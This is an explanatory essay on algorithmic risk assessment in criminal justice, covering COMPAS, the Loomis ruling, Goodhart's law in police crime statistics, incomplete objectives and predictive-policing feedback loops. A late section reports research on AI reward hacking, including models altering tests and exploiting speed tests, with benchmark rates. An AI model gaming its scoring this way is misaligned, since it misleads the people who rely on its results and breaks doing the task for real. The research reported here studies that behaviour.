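They first asked whether race itself raises a COMPAS score. Comparing averages could mislead if, for example, the black defendants were younger, so they used several methods to compare black defendants with otherwise similar people. One gives more weight to people whose characteristics are rare in their group, another discards people without a close match, and a third repeatedly splits the data into sets of similar people. Depending on the method, black defendants' scores were 12% to 19% higher.

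Next, they trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, on the same file of scores. Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to be rated high-risk in the file, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. Training a model to be right as often as possible can be enough to exaggerate a gap. If 55% of one group and 45% of another have high scores, and the model has no information except each person's group, it will be right most often if it predicts high scores for everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

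Finally, they added a constraint that the model must call roughly equal shares of black and other defendants low-risk. They checked its predictions against new arrests, after dealing with the error that Barenstein had found. The article's appendix gives these counts:

| Error | Standard model | Constrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants with no new arrest, called high-risk | 63 of 359 | 2 of 359 |
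| Other defendants with no new arrest, called high-risk | 27 of 444 | 1 of 444 |
| Black defendants with a new arrest, called low-risk | 107 of 262 | 250 of 262 |
| Other defendants with a new arrest, called low-risk | 124 of 179 | 171 of 179 |

(The article uses "positive" to mean high-risk in one place and low-risk in another. The table follows its conclusion, where a positive prediction means low-risk.)

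The constrained model wrongly flags almost nobody as high-risk, but only because it labels about 98% of each group low-risk. A rule that released everybody would also satisfy the constraint. A more informative version aimed for equal error rates. It was almost as accurate as the unconstrained model, with 944 correct predictions out of 1,244 compared with 952, but it wrongly flagged 102 fewer people and missed 110 more who had a new arrest. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a needless detention does compared with a missed reoffender.

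Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that the extra missed arrests need not make anyone less safe. In their view, the relevant danger is violent crime, and arrest records exaggerate how often black people offend. A constraint that corrects for no more than the bias in the records removes an error from the forecast. In the example of the two neighbourhoods, a rule that flagged the same share of people in each would be exactly right. They accept that a constraint could also correct too much.

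The evidence for this conclusion has several weaknesses:

- They never test whether the constrained model is better or worse at forecasting violence. ProPublica had reported on violent reoffending in the same county, so a partial test seems to have been possible.
- COMPAS has a separate score for violence. About a third of the scores in their file are of this type, so it is misleading to treat COMPAS as though it could only offer a forecast of any rearrest.
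- Their clearest evidence of unequal arrests concerns drugs. The bias could be much smaller or larger for robbery.
- The file contains scores that COMPAS produced, and the article treats them as the data that Northpointe trained it on. The regression shows what may happen when someone imitates COMPAS. It cannot show that COMPAS itself made the bias in arrest records worse.
- The article says that it controlled for criminal history, but its list of variables has no count of previous offences. Some of the 12% to 19% gap might come from longer records.

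Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are still right that a less accurate forecast of rearrest does not necessarily mean more crime. Their data don't show whether crime would increase in this case.

### What the Loomis ruling allowed

Eric Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS for a purpose its developer had not intended. Prosecutors in Wisconsin said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the shooting charges on terms that let the judge consider them at sentencing.

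A report to the judge included COMPAS scores that put Loomis at high risk on all three scales. It also warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender should go to prison. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment. He imposed consecutive sentences totalling 11 years, six in confinement and five under supervision.

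Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, or fair legal procedure, because he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, the score rested on data about other people, and it took his gender into account. An expert witness, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment, and that the judge could not know whether it compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

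In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether an offender could live safely under supervision, and what conditions to set for that supervision. But it forbade them to use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or to treat a score as the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence.

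The court required reports to judges to include written warnings about the tool's limits. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reported that the court was concerned about how the risk factors correlate with race, and noted that Wisconsin had not tested and adjusted COMPAS for its own population. Moving a tool to a new place can cause serious errors. Wang and colleagues say that violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common in some places that use the PSA as in its training data, so its thresholds lead to too many detentions.

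It mattered that COMPAS was originally used to plan treatment, because a high score has different consequences in treatment and sentencing. When a probation officer plans treatment, an offender's addiction and unemployment are reasons to offer help, and a mistaken score may waste a place on a course. At sentencing, the same facts can become reasons for prison, and a mistaken score may keep someone there for years. The court observed that sentencing has several purposes, only some of which concern recidivism.

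The developer of COMPAS said he did not design it for sentencing, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). But a 2015 paper from his company, Northpointe (now equivant), which Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote, recommended "more incarceration" for high-risk offenders, within the limits of public safety and proportionality. After the ruling, equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* said the state could continue to use COMPAS to help judges with sentencing.

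The court's distinction between considering a score and letting it determine a sentence is hard to apply. A judge who considers an offender too dangerous for probation will usually send them to prison, so a score that informs the judge's view of the danger also affects the sentence. The trial judge said that he would have given Loomis the same sentence without COMPAS. If so, the score did not change the outcome, but in a closer case it could determine the sentence, and a judge who listed enough other reasons would still appear to comply with the ruling.

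### Whether risk tools distort the law

Pruss argues that risk tools also change how people think about sentencing. She calls this domain distortion, and describes two forms of it.

The first involves legal formalism, the view that a law has one correct meaning which judges can apply mechanically. Legal realists reply that judges' decisions also depend on social circumstances and policy, and many think they should. Pruss prefers a middle position like the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's, in which legal principles limit judges but still require interpretation. A risk tool always gives the same answer for the same facts, and it cannot reinterpret the law as the world changes. Pruss concludes that using such a tool to make sentencing consistent assumes formalism.

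This argument is more convincing for a program that recommends sentences than for one that forecasts arrests, because a judge who is given a forecast still has to interpret the statute.

The other distortion blurs the line between guilt and punishment. Courts traditionally decide whether someone is guilty before they decide the sentence. A risk score makes the punishment for a present crime depend partly on a prediction of future guilt. COMPAS also uses facts about education and family relationships that have little to do with blame. When the US Sentencing Commission drew up its guidelines in the 1980s, it excluded characteristics such as age and race for this reason, even where they helped to predict recidivism. Pruss thinks a court that bases sentences on such facts has in effect adopted crime control as the purpose of punishment.

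Pruss acknowledges that judges considered dangerousness long before they had software, and that nobody yet knows how much the tools have changed their decisions. American federal law and English law already require judges to consider public protection. A tool adds a precise-looking number for only one of the purposes of sentencing. A judge may learn that an offender's risk is 8 out of 10, but no report gives a score for what the offender deserves. Wang and colleagues argue that prediction suits incapacitation better than rehabilitation, so agencies that rely on it may overlook measures that would help people to change or to attend court.

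But judges do not always follow the scores. Pruss cites studies from Kentucky in which judges were more likely to override a low-risk score and impose harsher bond conditions when the defendant was black.

A better target variable would not satisfy every critic. In *Beyond “Fairness”*, Sabera argues that punishing someone on the basis of a forecast fails to respect their ability to choose differently, however accurate and fair the forecast is. She would allow governments to use algorithms to study the causes of crime and design long-term policies to reduce it.

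### Changing the target in health care

An example from American health care shows how much the choice of target variable can matter. Hospitals used a commercial algorithm to find the patients with the greatest health needs for a programme of extra care, but the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care. Cost seemed a sensible proxy for need because very ill people tend to need expensive treatment.

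*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that less was spent on black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because black patients had poorer access to care. The algorithm forecast costs accurately for both groups, so black patients had to be more ill than white patients to get the same score. Suppose two people are equally ill, but one will cost $10,000 next year and the other, who cannot get time off work for appointments, will cost $7,000. If the threshold for extra care is $8,000, only the first gets it.

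When the researchers trained another model to predict patients' number of active chronic conditions instead of their cost, the share of black patients in the highest-priority group nearly doubled. They then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on a target that combined health and cost, which removed most of the racial disparity.

This solution was possible because hospitals keep records of illness as well as spending. It was imperfect because people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. Courts are worse off because they have no independent record of who commits crimes. When Pennsylvania changed its target from rearrest to reconviction, it excluded arrests that did not lead to conviction but could not add offences that police had missed.

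### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues think problems of this kind make a whole type of decision-making suspect. In what they call predictive optimisation, machine learning is used to forecast a future outcome for an individual, and someone makes a decision about that person based on the forecast. The term does not cover programs that imitate past sentencing decisions, or software that applies a written rule about who can receive a benefit.

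They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and chose eight important ones for closer study. These included tools for hiring, lending and health care. They report at least partial evidence that the same seven objections applied to all eight. Apart from the choice of target and the problem of moving tools between populations, they object that:

- an accurate forecast may not show which action would help
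- social outcomes are hard to predict for individuals
- error rates differ between groups
- a proper system of appeals would use up much of the time and money that the tool saves
- people may change their behaviour to get better scores, which is a form of Goodhart's law.

To show how these objections combine, they imagine a US state called West Dakota that replaces its minimum driving age with a forecast of each applicant's accident risk. Accidents are rare, so the developers use speeding violations as a proxy. Wealth and neighbourhood are strong predictors, and some families move to improve their scores. Teenagers who fail cannot find out why. The roads become safer, but by much less than the state expected.

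Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimisation should be presumed illegitimate. They say campaigners now have to prove that a tool is harmful. Under their proposal, a project could go ahead only if the developers and the agencies that use the tool justified it first.

One reply is that people already make decisions with proxies. A minimum driving age of 16 uses age as a proxy for maturity, and it excludes some careful 15-year-olds. Judges also use proxies, and theirs can be harder to see. Pruss describes an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn in which US federal judges decided fictitious cases. The researchers varied how strongly precedent supported the defendant and how likeable the defendant seemed. The defendant's legally irrelevant personal characteristics predicted the decisions better than precedent did, but the judges cited only legal principles in their written reasons.

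Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and often biased. They also accept that a predictive tool must have a definite target variable, while judges need not state their goals even vaguely. ProPublica could compare thousands of COMPAS scores with later arrests, but nobody could do the same with a judge's unrecorded impressions.

This is a good reason to reject the idea that a court without software would be free of proxies, but it does not show that a particular tool makes better decisions. An error in a statewide tool can affect every defendant in the same way, not just those in one judge's courtroom. A judge who uses a risk score also still has the prejudices that Spamann and Klöhn found, so the court may end up with both sets of proxies.

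A simpler tool's proxies could at least be easier to inspect. Wang and colleagues note that well-designed formulas that people can calculate by hand often predict about as well as machine learning. If a court published such a formula, a defendant could check the arithmetic and argue that a factor was unfair. But if the formula were based on arrest records, it would still overestimate the risk posed by people in heavily policed neighbourhoods.

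## What goes wrong when the crime rate is the goal

Risk assessments forecast what police will record. A system that had to reduce recorded crime could also change what police record. Suppose a government gave a system this single objective and let it direct patrols, set police procedures and decide whom courts detain and punish. It could lower the number in at least four ways that nobody wants:

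| Method | Example | What the law loses |
|---|---|---|
| Recording less | Officers turn victims away, or write down a robbery as lost property | Protection of the public, since police no longer know where crime happens |
| Moving crime elsewhere | Patrols push drug dealers into the next town, where another force counts their offences | Crime reduction, since the total stays the same |
| Detaining low-risk people | Courts jail anyone with the slightest chance of offending | Liberty, which bail law also protects |
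| Punishing the innocent | Courts convict somebody for every notorious crime, to frighten others | Just punishment, since the prisoner did nothing |

The objective gives no weight to the harm of detention, so under the bail rule any risk of an offence justifies detaining someone. If 1,000 people each have a 2% chance of committing an offence, detaining them all prevents about 20 offences and jails about 980 people who would not have committed one.

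Better measurement would help with the first two methods. Officers would gain nothing by turning victims away if the government counted crimes through a survey of victims, and a national count would include the dealers in the next town. But mass detention and the punishment of innocent people can reduce real crime, so they would still be attractive even if the count were perfect.

### The sheriff's choice and the cost of enforcement

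In 1957, the philosopher H. J. McCloskey objected to utilitarianism with an example about punishing an innocent man. In the example, people blame a black man for a rape that the sheriff knows he did not commit. The sheriff could frame him to prevent race riots that would probably kill several people. McCloskey thought utilitarianism requires the sheriff to frame the man, and that this would plainly be unjust.

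Utilitarians often reply that such secrets come out and that people then stop trusting the courts. They can also count the innocent man's suffering against the lives saved. But a system that minimises recorded crime gives his suffering no weight. Framing him is itself a crime, but nobody would record it, so the system would not count that either. A constraint based on desert would rule out framing him.

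The American economist Gary Becker gave a different reason for rejecting the lowest possible crime rate as a goal. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), he argued that the best level of crime is usually above zero, because enforcement has costs. In his model, the best policy minimises the sum of the net harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them.

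Suppose a town has 1,000 burglaries a year, and each does £8,000 of harm. The first £1 million spent on enforcement prevents 400 burglaries, the second prevents 200 and the third prevents 100. The second million is worth spending, since it prevents £1.6 million of harm. The third prevents only £800,000 of harm, so the town should stop at £2 million and accept 400 burglaries a year. A system that only minimised burglary would keep spending as long as each extra million prevented at least one more burglary.

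Becker's method requires putting a price on every crime and every punishment. He also subtracted the offender's gain from the victim's loss, which few people would accept for a crime such as rape. His main conclusion doesn't depend on that subtraction, because the calculation for the example town leaves out whatever the burglars gain and the town still does best with some burglary.

### Goodhart's law

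Goodhart's law describes a tendency, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating it and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with making it popular.

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise them. The police examples here are invented.

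- Regressional: the measure and the purpose are imperfectly correlated, so the best scores are partly luck. The district with the largest fall in recorded crime probably had a good year as well as good policing. Similarly, a basketball team that chose players only by height would get tall players who were not the best available.
- Extremal: the relationship holds for ordinary values but breaks down at extreme ones. A 5% fall in recorded crime may usually mean less crime, while a 90% fall in one year more likely means that officers have stopped filing reports.
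- Causal: the measure and the purpose go together, but changing the measure does not change the purpose. Safe districts make few emergency calls, but disconnecting the telephones would not make a district safe.
- Adversarial: somebody manipulates the measure, as when an officer records a burglary as trespass.

The harm from making the crime rate the goal depends partly on how large the errors in the measure can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the model M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the true goal and ξ the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancies are normally distributed, so very large ones are extremely rare, choosing the highest M still tends to give a fairly high G. The paper calls this a weak form of the law. If huge discrepancies are common enough compared with huge values of G, the strong form can appear, in which a higher M goes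 with a lower G among the top scores.

Police statistics could plausibly behave in this second way, because a change in how crimes are recorded can halve a figure overnight, which better policing rarely does. A government that tested a measure only on ordinary districts might find that it worked well, and then use it to reward the few districts where it was misleading.

### Police statistics as targets

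Police forces have worked with numerical targets for decades, and inspectors have often checked their records. HMIC's *Crime Recording* (2014), an official inspection of all 43 police forces in England and Wales, estimated that they failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, or more than 800,000 crimes a year. The share was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences. Inspectors also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a crime record and judged 664 wrong, including more than 200 concerning rape.

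The inspectors looked for dishonest manipulation but found little firm evidence of it. They mainly blamed poor supervision and officers who did not know the rules, but some forces admitted that pressure to meet targets had distorted their recording in the past. The main fault was leaving crimes out, since the crimes that forces did record were usually in the right category.

Recording accuracy later rose from 80.5% in 2014 to 92.4% in the inspections of 2021 to 2022, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024). If people had reported the same number of crimes throughout, that improvement would have raised recorded crime by about 15%. The crime-minimising system would treat this increase as a failure. The regulator also heard that some forces now record doubtful crimes to avoid being marked down by inspectors,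 so the inspection result has itself become a target.

The evidence from New York points more strongly to deliberate manipulation. In 1994 the city's police department introduced CompStat, a management system that combines computer maps of crime with regular meetings at which commanders answer for their figures. In *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting*, Eterno, Verma and Silverman (2014) analysed an anonymous survey of 1,770 retired New York officers. They asked whether the officers personally knew of any crime report changed to make the numbers look better. The share who said yes was 30.3% among those who retired before CompStat, 34.5% among those who retired between 1994 and 2001, and 55.5% among those who retired between 2002 and 2012.

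The last group also remembered more pressure to reduce serious crime, rating it 6.36 on average on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.46 among officers who left before CompStat. Both groups remembered almost the same pressure to report crime accurately, at 5.28 and 5.25. Hospital figures add to the suspicion. Emergency-room visits for assault rose by 90% between 1999 and 2006, while the police reported a substantial fall in assaults.

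The survey cannot show how many reports officers changed. Fewer than half of the retired officers replied, and some may have described things they only heard about. The comparison between periods is also flawed because officers who retired after CompStat began had to answer only about their experience since 1994. The last group therefore had up to 18 years to see a manipulated report, while the group before it had at most eight. Some of the rise from 34.5% to 55.5% may come from that difference.

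There is also good evidence that crime in New York really fell. According to The Society Pages, a sociology website, recorded car thefts fell by about 90% after 1993 and homicides by about 76%. Both are hard to hide, because car owners need a police report to claim insurance and a homicide leaves a body. Grand larceny, which officers can downgrade by lowering the value of the stolen goods, fell by only about 55%. If false records explained most of the decline, grand larceny should have fallen the most. Most likely, crime fell a great deal and some officers made the fall look larger.

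The police commissioner appointed a committee of former federal prosecutors, which reported in 2013. It called the department's audits "robust" but wanted better protection against error and manipulation, according to DNAinfo's *NYPD audit finds thousands of crimes were downgraded* (2013). It also disputed the claim that pressure from above had caused the downgrading of crimes (Morganteen, 2013).

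A similar dispute broke out in Washington, DC. The House Oversight Committee's *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), written by its Republican staff after eight interviews with police commanders, accused the police chief of undermining the accuracy of crime data. The Associated Press (2025) reported that federal prosecutors had separately found many misclassified reports, though neither investigation found grounds for criminal charges. In July 2026 the city's inspector general described a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" of controls over crime data between 2015 and 2025 but did not report any fraud. The inspector general connected the errors with the closure of an independent review unit in 2013 (Fields, 2026, *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls*).

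### Objectives that leave something out

An objective that omits something people value can also do harm, even when every measurement is accurate. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out the conditions under which this harm has no limit.

In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, such as safety, liberty and privacy, and are better off with more of each. People give a system an objective that covers only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Resources are limited, so once they are fully in use, the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level. The system raises its objective as far as these limits allow.

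Their first theorem is that if the system settles into a final state, every attribute left out of its objective will be at its lowest level. Otherwise the system could lower one of those attributes slightly, use the freed resources to increase something in its objective, and get a better score.

The second theorem concerns how bad the result can be. Choose any level of human welfare, however low. The system will eventually push welfare down to that level or below it if two conditions hold:

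1. Moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of possible states with welfare of at least u is closed and bounded for every u.) This is typically true when extra amounts of each attribute become less and less valuable.
2. At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

For example, let x be safety and y be liberty. Both start at 0, and x + y cannot exceed 0, so gaining a unit of safety means giving up a unit of liberty. The harm from crime is 64/2ˣ and the harm from lost liberty is 1/2ʸ, so each trade halves the harm from crime and doubles the harm from lost liberty.

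| Units of liberty given up | Harm from crime | Harm from lost liberty | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 1 | 65 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 6 | 1 | 64 | 65 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 1,024 | 1,024.06 |

A system that maximises safety alone does a lot of good at first. After three units, each further unit does more harm than good, and by six units people are no better off than when the system started. Beyond that, the net harm grows without limit, even though crime has almost disappeared.

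The harm is limited if liberty cannot fall very far. If a constitution kept liberty from falling more than four units, the total harm would be 20, which is slightly worse than the best possible result but much better than 65. With a limit of eight units, the total would be 256.25. An incomplete objective can be useful or disastrous, depending on how far the values it leaves out can fall.

The theorem also assumes that the system has the power to keep making trades. A risk tool that advises a judge has much less power than that. Real liberty does have a lowest level, with everyone locked up, but most people would regard that as catastrophic.

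### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Predictive policing software uses past incidents to decide where to send patrols. The patrols then find new incidents, which go back into the software. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied this process with a model from probability theory, an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for past incidents in neighbourhood A and black balls for past incidents in neighbourhood B. Each day has three steps:

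1. The software draws a ball at random and sends an officer to that neighbourhood.
2. It puts the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose the urn starts with equal numbers of red balls, which stand for neighbourhood A, and black balls, which stand for B. An officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. On the first day, the chance of adding a red ball is 0.5 × 10%, or 5%, and the chance of adding a black one is 5.5%. Black balls tend to gain a small lead, so the software sends more patrols to B, and those patrols add more black balls. In the long run all the patrols go to B, although a split in proportion to crime would send about 48% of them to A. If the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the final split depends on the starting balls and on luck, and the software never corrects it to match the equal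 rates.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with data from Oakland, California. They compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rate. A proportional split would send 56.7% of patrols to the busier area, but the urn model sent all of them there. The officers in the model honestly record everything they find, so the error comes entirely from where they look.

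Reports from residents reduce the problem, because people can call the police regardless of where the patrols are. If reports and patrol discoveries count equally, about 60% of patrols go to the busier Oakland area under the paper's formula. This is much closer to 56.7%, but it depends on the generous assumption that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate. The version without reports may be more realistic for drug offences, which rarely have a victim to call the police.

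The correction is to discard some of the incidents that patrols find. If 90% of patrols go to A, the software ignores 90% of the incidents found there and 10% of those found in B. If crime occurs on 10% of days in both neighbourhoods, patrols find it on 9% of days in A and 1% in B. After the correction, the software counts crime on 0.9% of days in each, so it treats them alike. In simulations, this kept both the urn and PredPol, a commercial policing program, close to the true rates.

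The correction works only if an officer is equally good at finding crime in both places. If police stop and search more people per visit in A, the records will still exaggerate crime there, as with the unequal arrest rates that affect risk tools. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail in such cases.

### When fewer mistakes mean more crime

*Machine Learning and Deterrence* (Chen and Sigstad, 2022) shows that if a court ignores crime figures and tries to make as few mistakes as possible about guilt, it can remove people's reasons to obey the law, even with perfect data. Chen and Sigstad assume an algorithm that correctly calculates the probability that a defendant is guilty, given everything in the file. The rule with the fewest errors convicts whenever that probability is above a threshold. If convicting one innocent person is as bad as acquitting ten guilty ones,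 the threshold is about 91%.

In their model, people commit a crime if the gain from it exceeds the increase in their expected punishment. Deterrence therefore depends on the difference between the punishment they can expect if guilty and if innocent. A court that convicts 65% of guilty people and 5% of innocent ones deters crime much better than one that convicts 65% of both. McCloskey's sheriff faces the same difficulty, because framing an innocent person deters others only while they believe that person is guilty.

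The trouble comes from mixing two kinds of information. Evidence, such as a fingerprint, depends on whether the person committed the crime. Fixed characteristics, such as age or social background, do not. An algorithm that minimises errors uses both, and convicts when

s > (1 − a)/a × k/(1 − k).

Here a is the share of the defendant's group who are guilty, k is the threshold, and s is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the defendant were guilty than if they were innocent. With a threshold of 90%, the rule requires very different evidence for different groups:

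| Share of the group who are guilty | Value of s needed to convict |
|---|---|
| 1% | More than 891 |
| 50% | More than 9 |
| 95% | More than 0.47 |

Members of the first group can offend with little fear of conviction. A member of the last group may go to prison even when s is below 1, meaning that the evidence is more likely if they are innocent than if they are guilty. In the extreme cases, where nobody or everybody in a group is guilty, the court treats all its members alike, so none of them has any reason to obey the law.

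If the algorithm keeps learning as people respond, things can get worse. Everyone offending is always an equilibrium, a state in which nobody has a reason to change their behaviour, and no equilibrium is free of crime. If fixed characteristics reveal exactly how much a person would gain from crime, everyone offends.

Even without the fixed characteristics, the rule would depend on the overall crime rate and would convict almost nobody once crime became rare. Chen and Sigstad instead divide the odds of guilt, given the evidence, by the odds of guilt in the whole population. This leaves only the strength of the evidence. But somebody must specify what counts as evidence, because a program that only finds patterns in data cannot work out which facts the crime caused.

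The paper is theoretical. It describes a planned test on 14 million Brazilian labour lawsuits but gives no results, and its most extreme outcomes arise only if people know how the court treats their group. It is also about deciding guilt, so it does not apply directly to risk scores at sentencing, which add to the punishment only after a conviction. Still, courts already follow part of its advice. American federal rules generally forbid using a person's character to prove that they acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion.

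### Ways to limit the damage

An independent measure of crime is the most direct protection against false records. The Crime Survey for England and Wales asks households about their experience of crime, so police cannot improve its results by turning victims away. The Office for Statistics Regulation considers it the best guide to long-term trends in the crimes it covers. However, it provides little information about homicide and other rare crimes, and it lost its official accreditation for a time because of poor response rates. Its figures have also diverged from police records, and by 2024 statisticians had not established why. A more accurate count would also do nothing to prevent mass detention.

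Constraints deal with that problem more directly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a system cannot change anything its objective omits, every improvement in its score is a real improvement. But somebody has to list the omitted values, and the list may be long. A strict constraint can also prevent any progress. In the two-variable example, any increase in safety reduces liberty, so a system that had to keep liberty constant could not increase safety. A ban on convicting people known to be innocent would limit progress much less, and it is already part of the law.

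Another remedy is to limit how hard the system optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several proposals of this kind. In the two-variable example, stopping after three units gives the best possible result. But recorded crime keeps falling after the third unit just as it did before, so someone must also monitor liberty to know when to stop.

People could instead change the objective as they learn. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates can keep improving welfare if each new objective covers the attributes people currently care about most. The system must also work slowly compared with the people checking it, avoid wasting resources and let them change its objective. Police statistics show one drawback of this approach. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, regularly revises the rules for counting crimes, which makes it hard to tell whether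 a change in the figures comes from a change in crime or only from the new rules.

### Do more capable AI systems exploit their objectives more?

Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. For example, a model asked to write a working program might alter the tests that check it. More capable models could be worse, because they are better at finding flaws. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) warned that its results might not hold once models could deliberately manipulate their scoring.

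Some evidence supports this concern. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that, in one coding environment, reward hacking appeared only in models above a certain size. In 2025 the evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI's o3, a strong model at the time, had exploited tests that measured speed.

Later comparisons do not show that models exploit the scoring steadily more as their ability increases. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave models tasks that required software tools. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at 88.5% of them and never exploited the scoring, while the older GPT-4o succeeded at 79.5% and exploited it 0.9% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate of exploitation, at 13.9%. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 games, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best combined record of winning honestly and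 leaving the loopholes alone.

Training seems to matter at least as much as ability. DeepSeek-R1-Zero comes from the same family as DeepSeek-V3, which exploited the scoring only 0.6% of the time. The main difference is that R1-Zero had extra reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of this research, calls the comparison suggestive but draws no general conclusion about model size, because models also differ in their design, instructions and tasks.

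Task difficulty also matters. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models on 20 programming tasks and found that more of the models tended to try cheating on harder tasks. The two tasks that no model tried to cheat on were among the easiest. The paper also concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users had reported in earlier ones, though it tested only one recent Claude model, Claude Opus 4.8. A model that behaves well on today's tasks might therefore still cheat on a task near the limit of its ability, and reducing a country's crime would be much harder than fixing a program.

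Developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score answers during training. Larger reward models are not reliably harder to fool. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight on choosing between a good answer and one written to exploit the scoring. They chose the good answer between 68% and 84% of the time on average, and the largest did worse than several smaller ones on most types of trick.

All these tests use code, games or written answers, and none involves a court or a police force. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found that a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. A low rate of cheating on programming tasks is therefore weak evidence about how the same model would pursue a target for recorded crime.

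## How much crime prevention is worth how much liberty

A system that balances crime prevention against liberty needs a weight for each. Researchers have looked for these weights in public surveys and in judges' past decisions. Most of this work concerns bail, where the decision depends mainly on a forecast.

### What better forecasts could achieve in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used more than 500,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 to test whether a machine learning program could choose whom to jail before trial better than judges do. The program learned to use the case information available to judges at the hearing, except the defendant's race and ethnicity, to predict who would miss court. In simulations, it reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing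 crime.

"Crime" in these figures chiefly means failing to appear in court. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), a federally funded digest of an earlier version of the study, reports a fall of 24.7% in missed court dates and 11.1% in other types of crime. The researchers chose this measure because the risk of missing court was the only legal ground for detention in New York's less serious cases, but a reader who takes 24.7% to be a fall in robberies will overestimate how useful the program is.

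Judges had the most trouble judging the riskiest defendants. They released about half of the 1% of defendants whom the program rated most likely to miss court. People in that group missed court 3.6 times as often as defendants in general, and police rearrested them 2.4 times as often.

Chance helps with the selective labels problem, the lack of outcomes for people in jail. Within the same courtroom and shift, New York cases go to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a strict judge releases 800 of another 1,000. Researchers can then compare the program with the strict judge:

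1. They start with the 900 people the lenient judge released, whose later behaviour is on record.
2. The program picks the 100 riskiest of them, and the researchers treat those 100 as jailed.
3. The researchers compare the remaining 800 with the 800 whom the strict judge released.

If 80 people in the program's group missed court and 110 in the strict judge's group did, the program chose better. This comparison doesn't require guessing about anyone who was in jail.

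This method can show what would happen if a lenient judge jailed more people, but not what would happen if a court released people whom even the most lenient judges jail. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues ran simulations for those defendants under several assumptions about how much judges had relied on facts missing from the data. Both simulations behind the headline figures release some people whom judges had jailed, so both figures depend partly on such assumptions.

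### Omitted payoffs

A program can forecast missed court dates better than a judge and still make worse decisions, if the judge also has other aims. Suppose a judge releases a mother who has a 40% chance of missing court, because nobody else can look after her children. The same judge jails a man with a 10% chance of missing court, because he has threatened to attack his wife. Anyone who grades the judge only on missed court dates will count both decisions as mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted-payoff bias, where a payoff is anything the decision-maker cares about.

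They checked the outcomes they could measure. The simulated program reduced every category of crime, including violent crime. They also tried a rule that kept the black and Hispanic share of people in jail no higher than their share of all defendants. Under that rule, missed court dates fell by 23.0% instead of 24.7%, so this kind of racial balance would have made the program only slightly less effective at reducing them.

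Other things that judges weigh are missing from court data. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examines the written reasons for bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, that did not fit the court's records. Some mismatches came from badly completed forms, and others from crimes in other counties or details that the judge learnt at the hearing. One judge described a man who had dragged his wife, dropped her so that she hit her head, and punched her again when she stood up. A program given only the charge and the man's criminal record could not take these details into account.

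### A better forecast still leaves a choice

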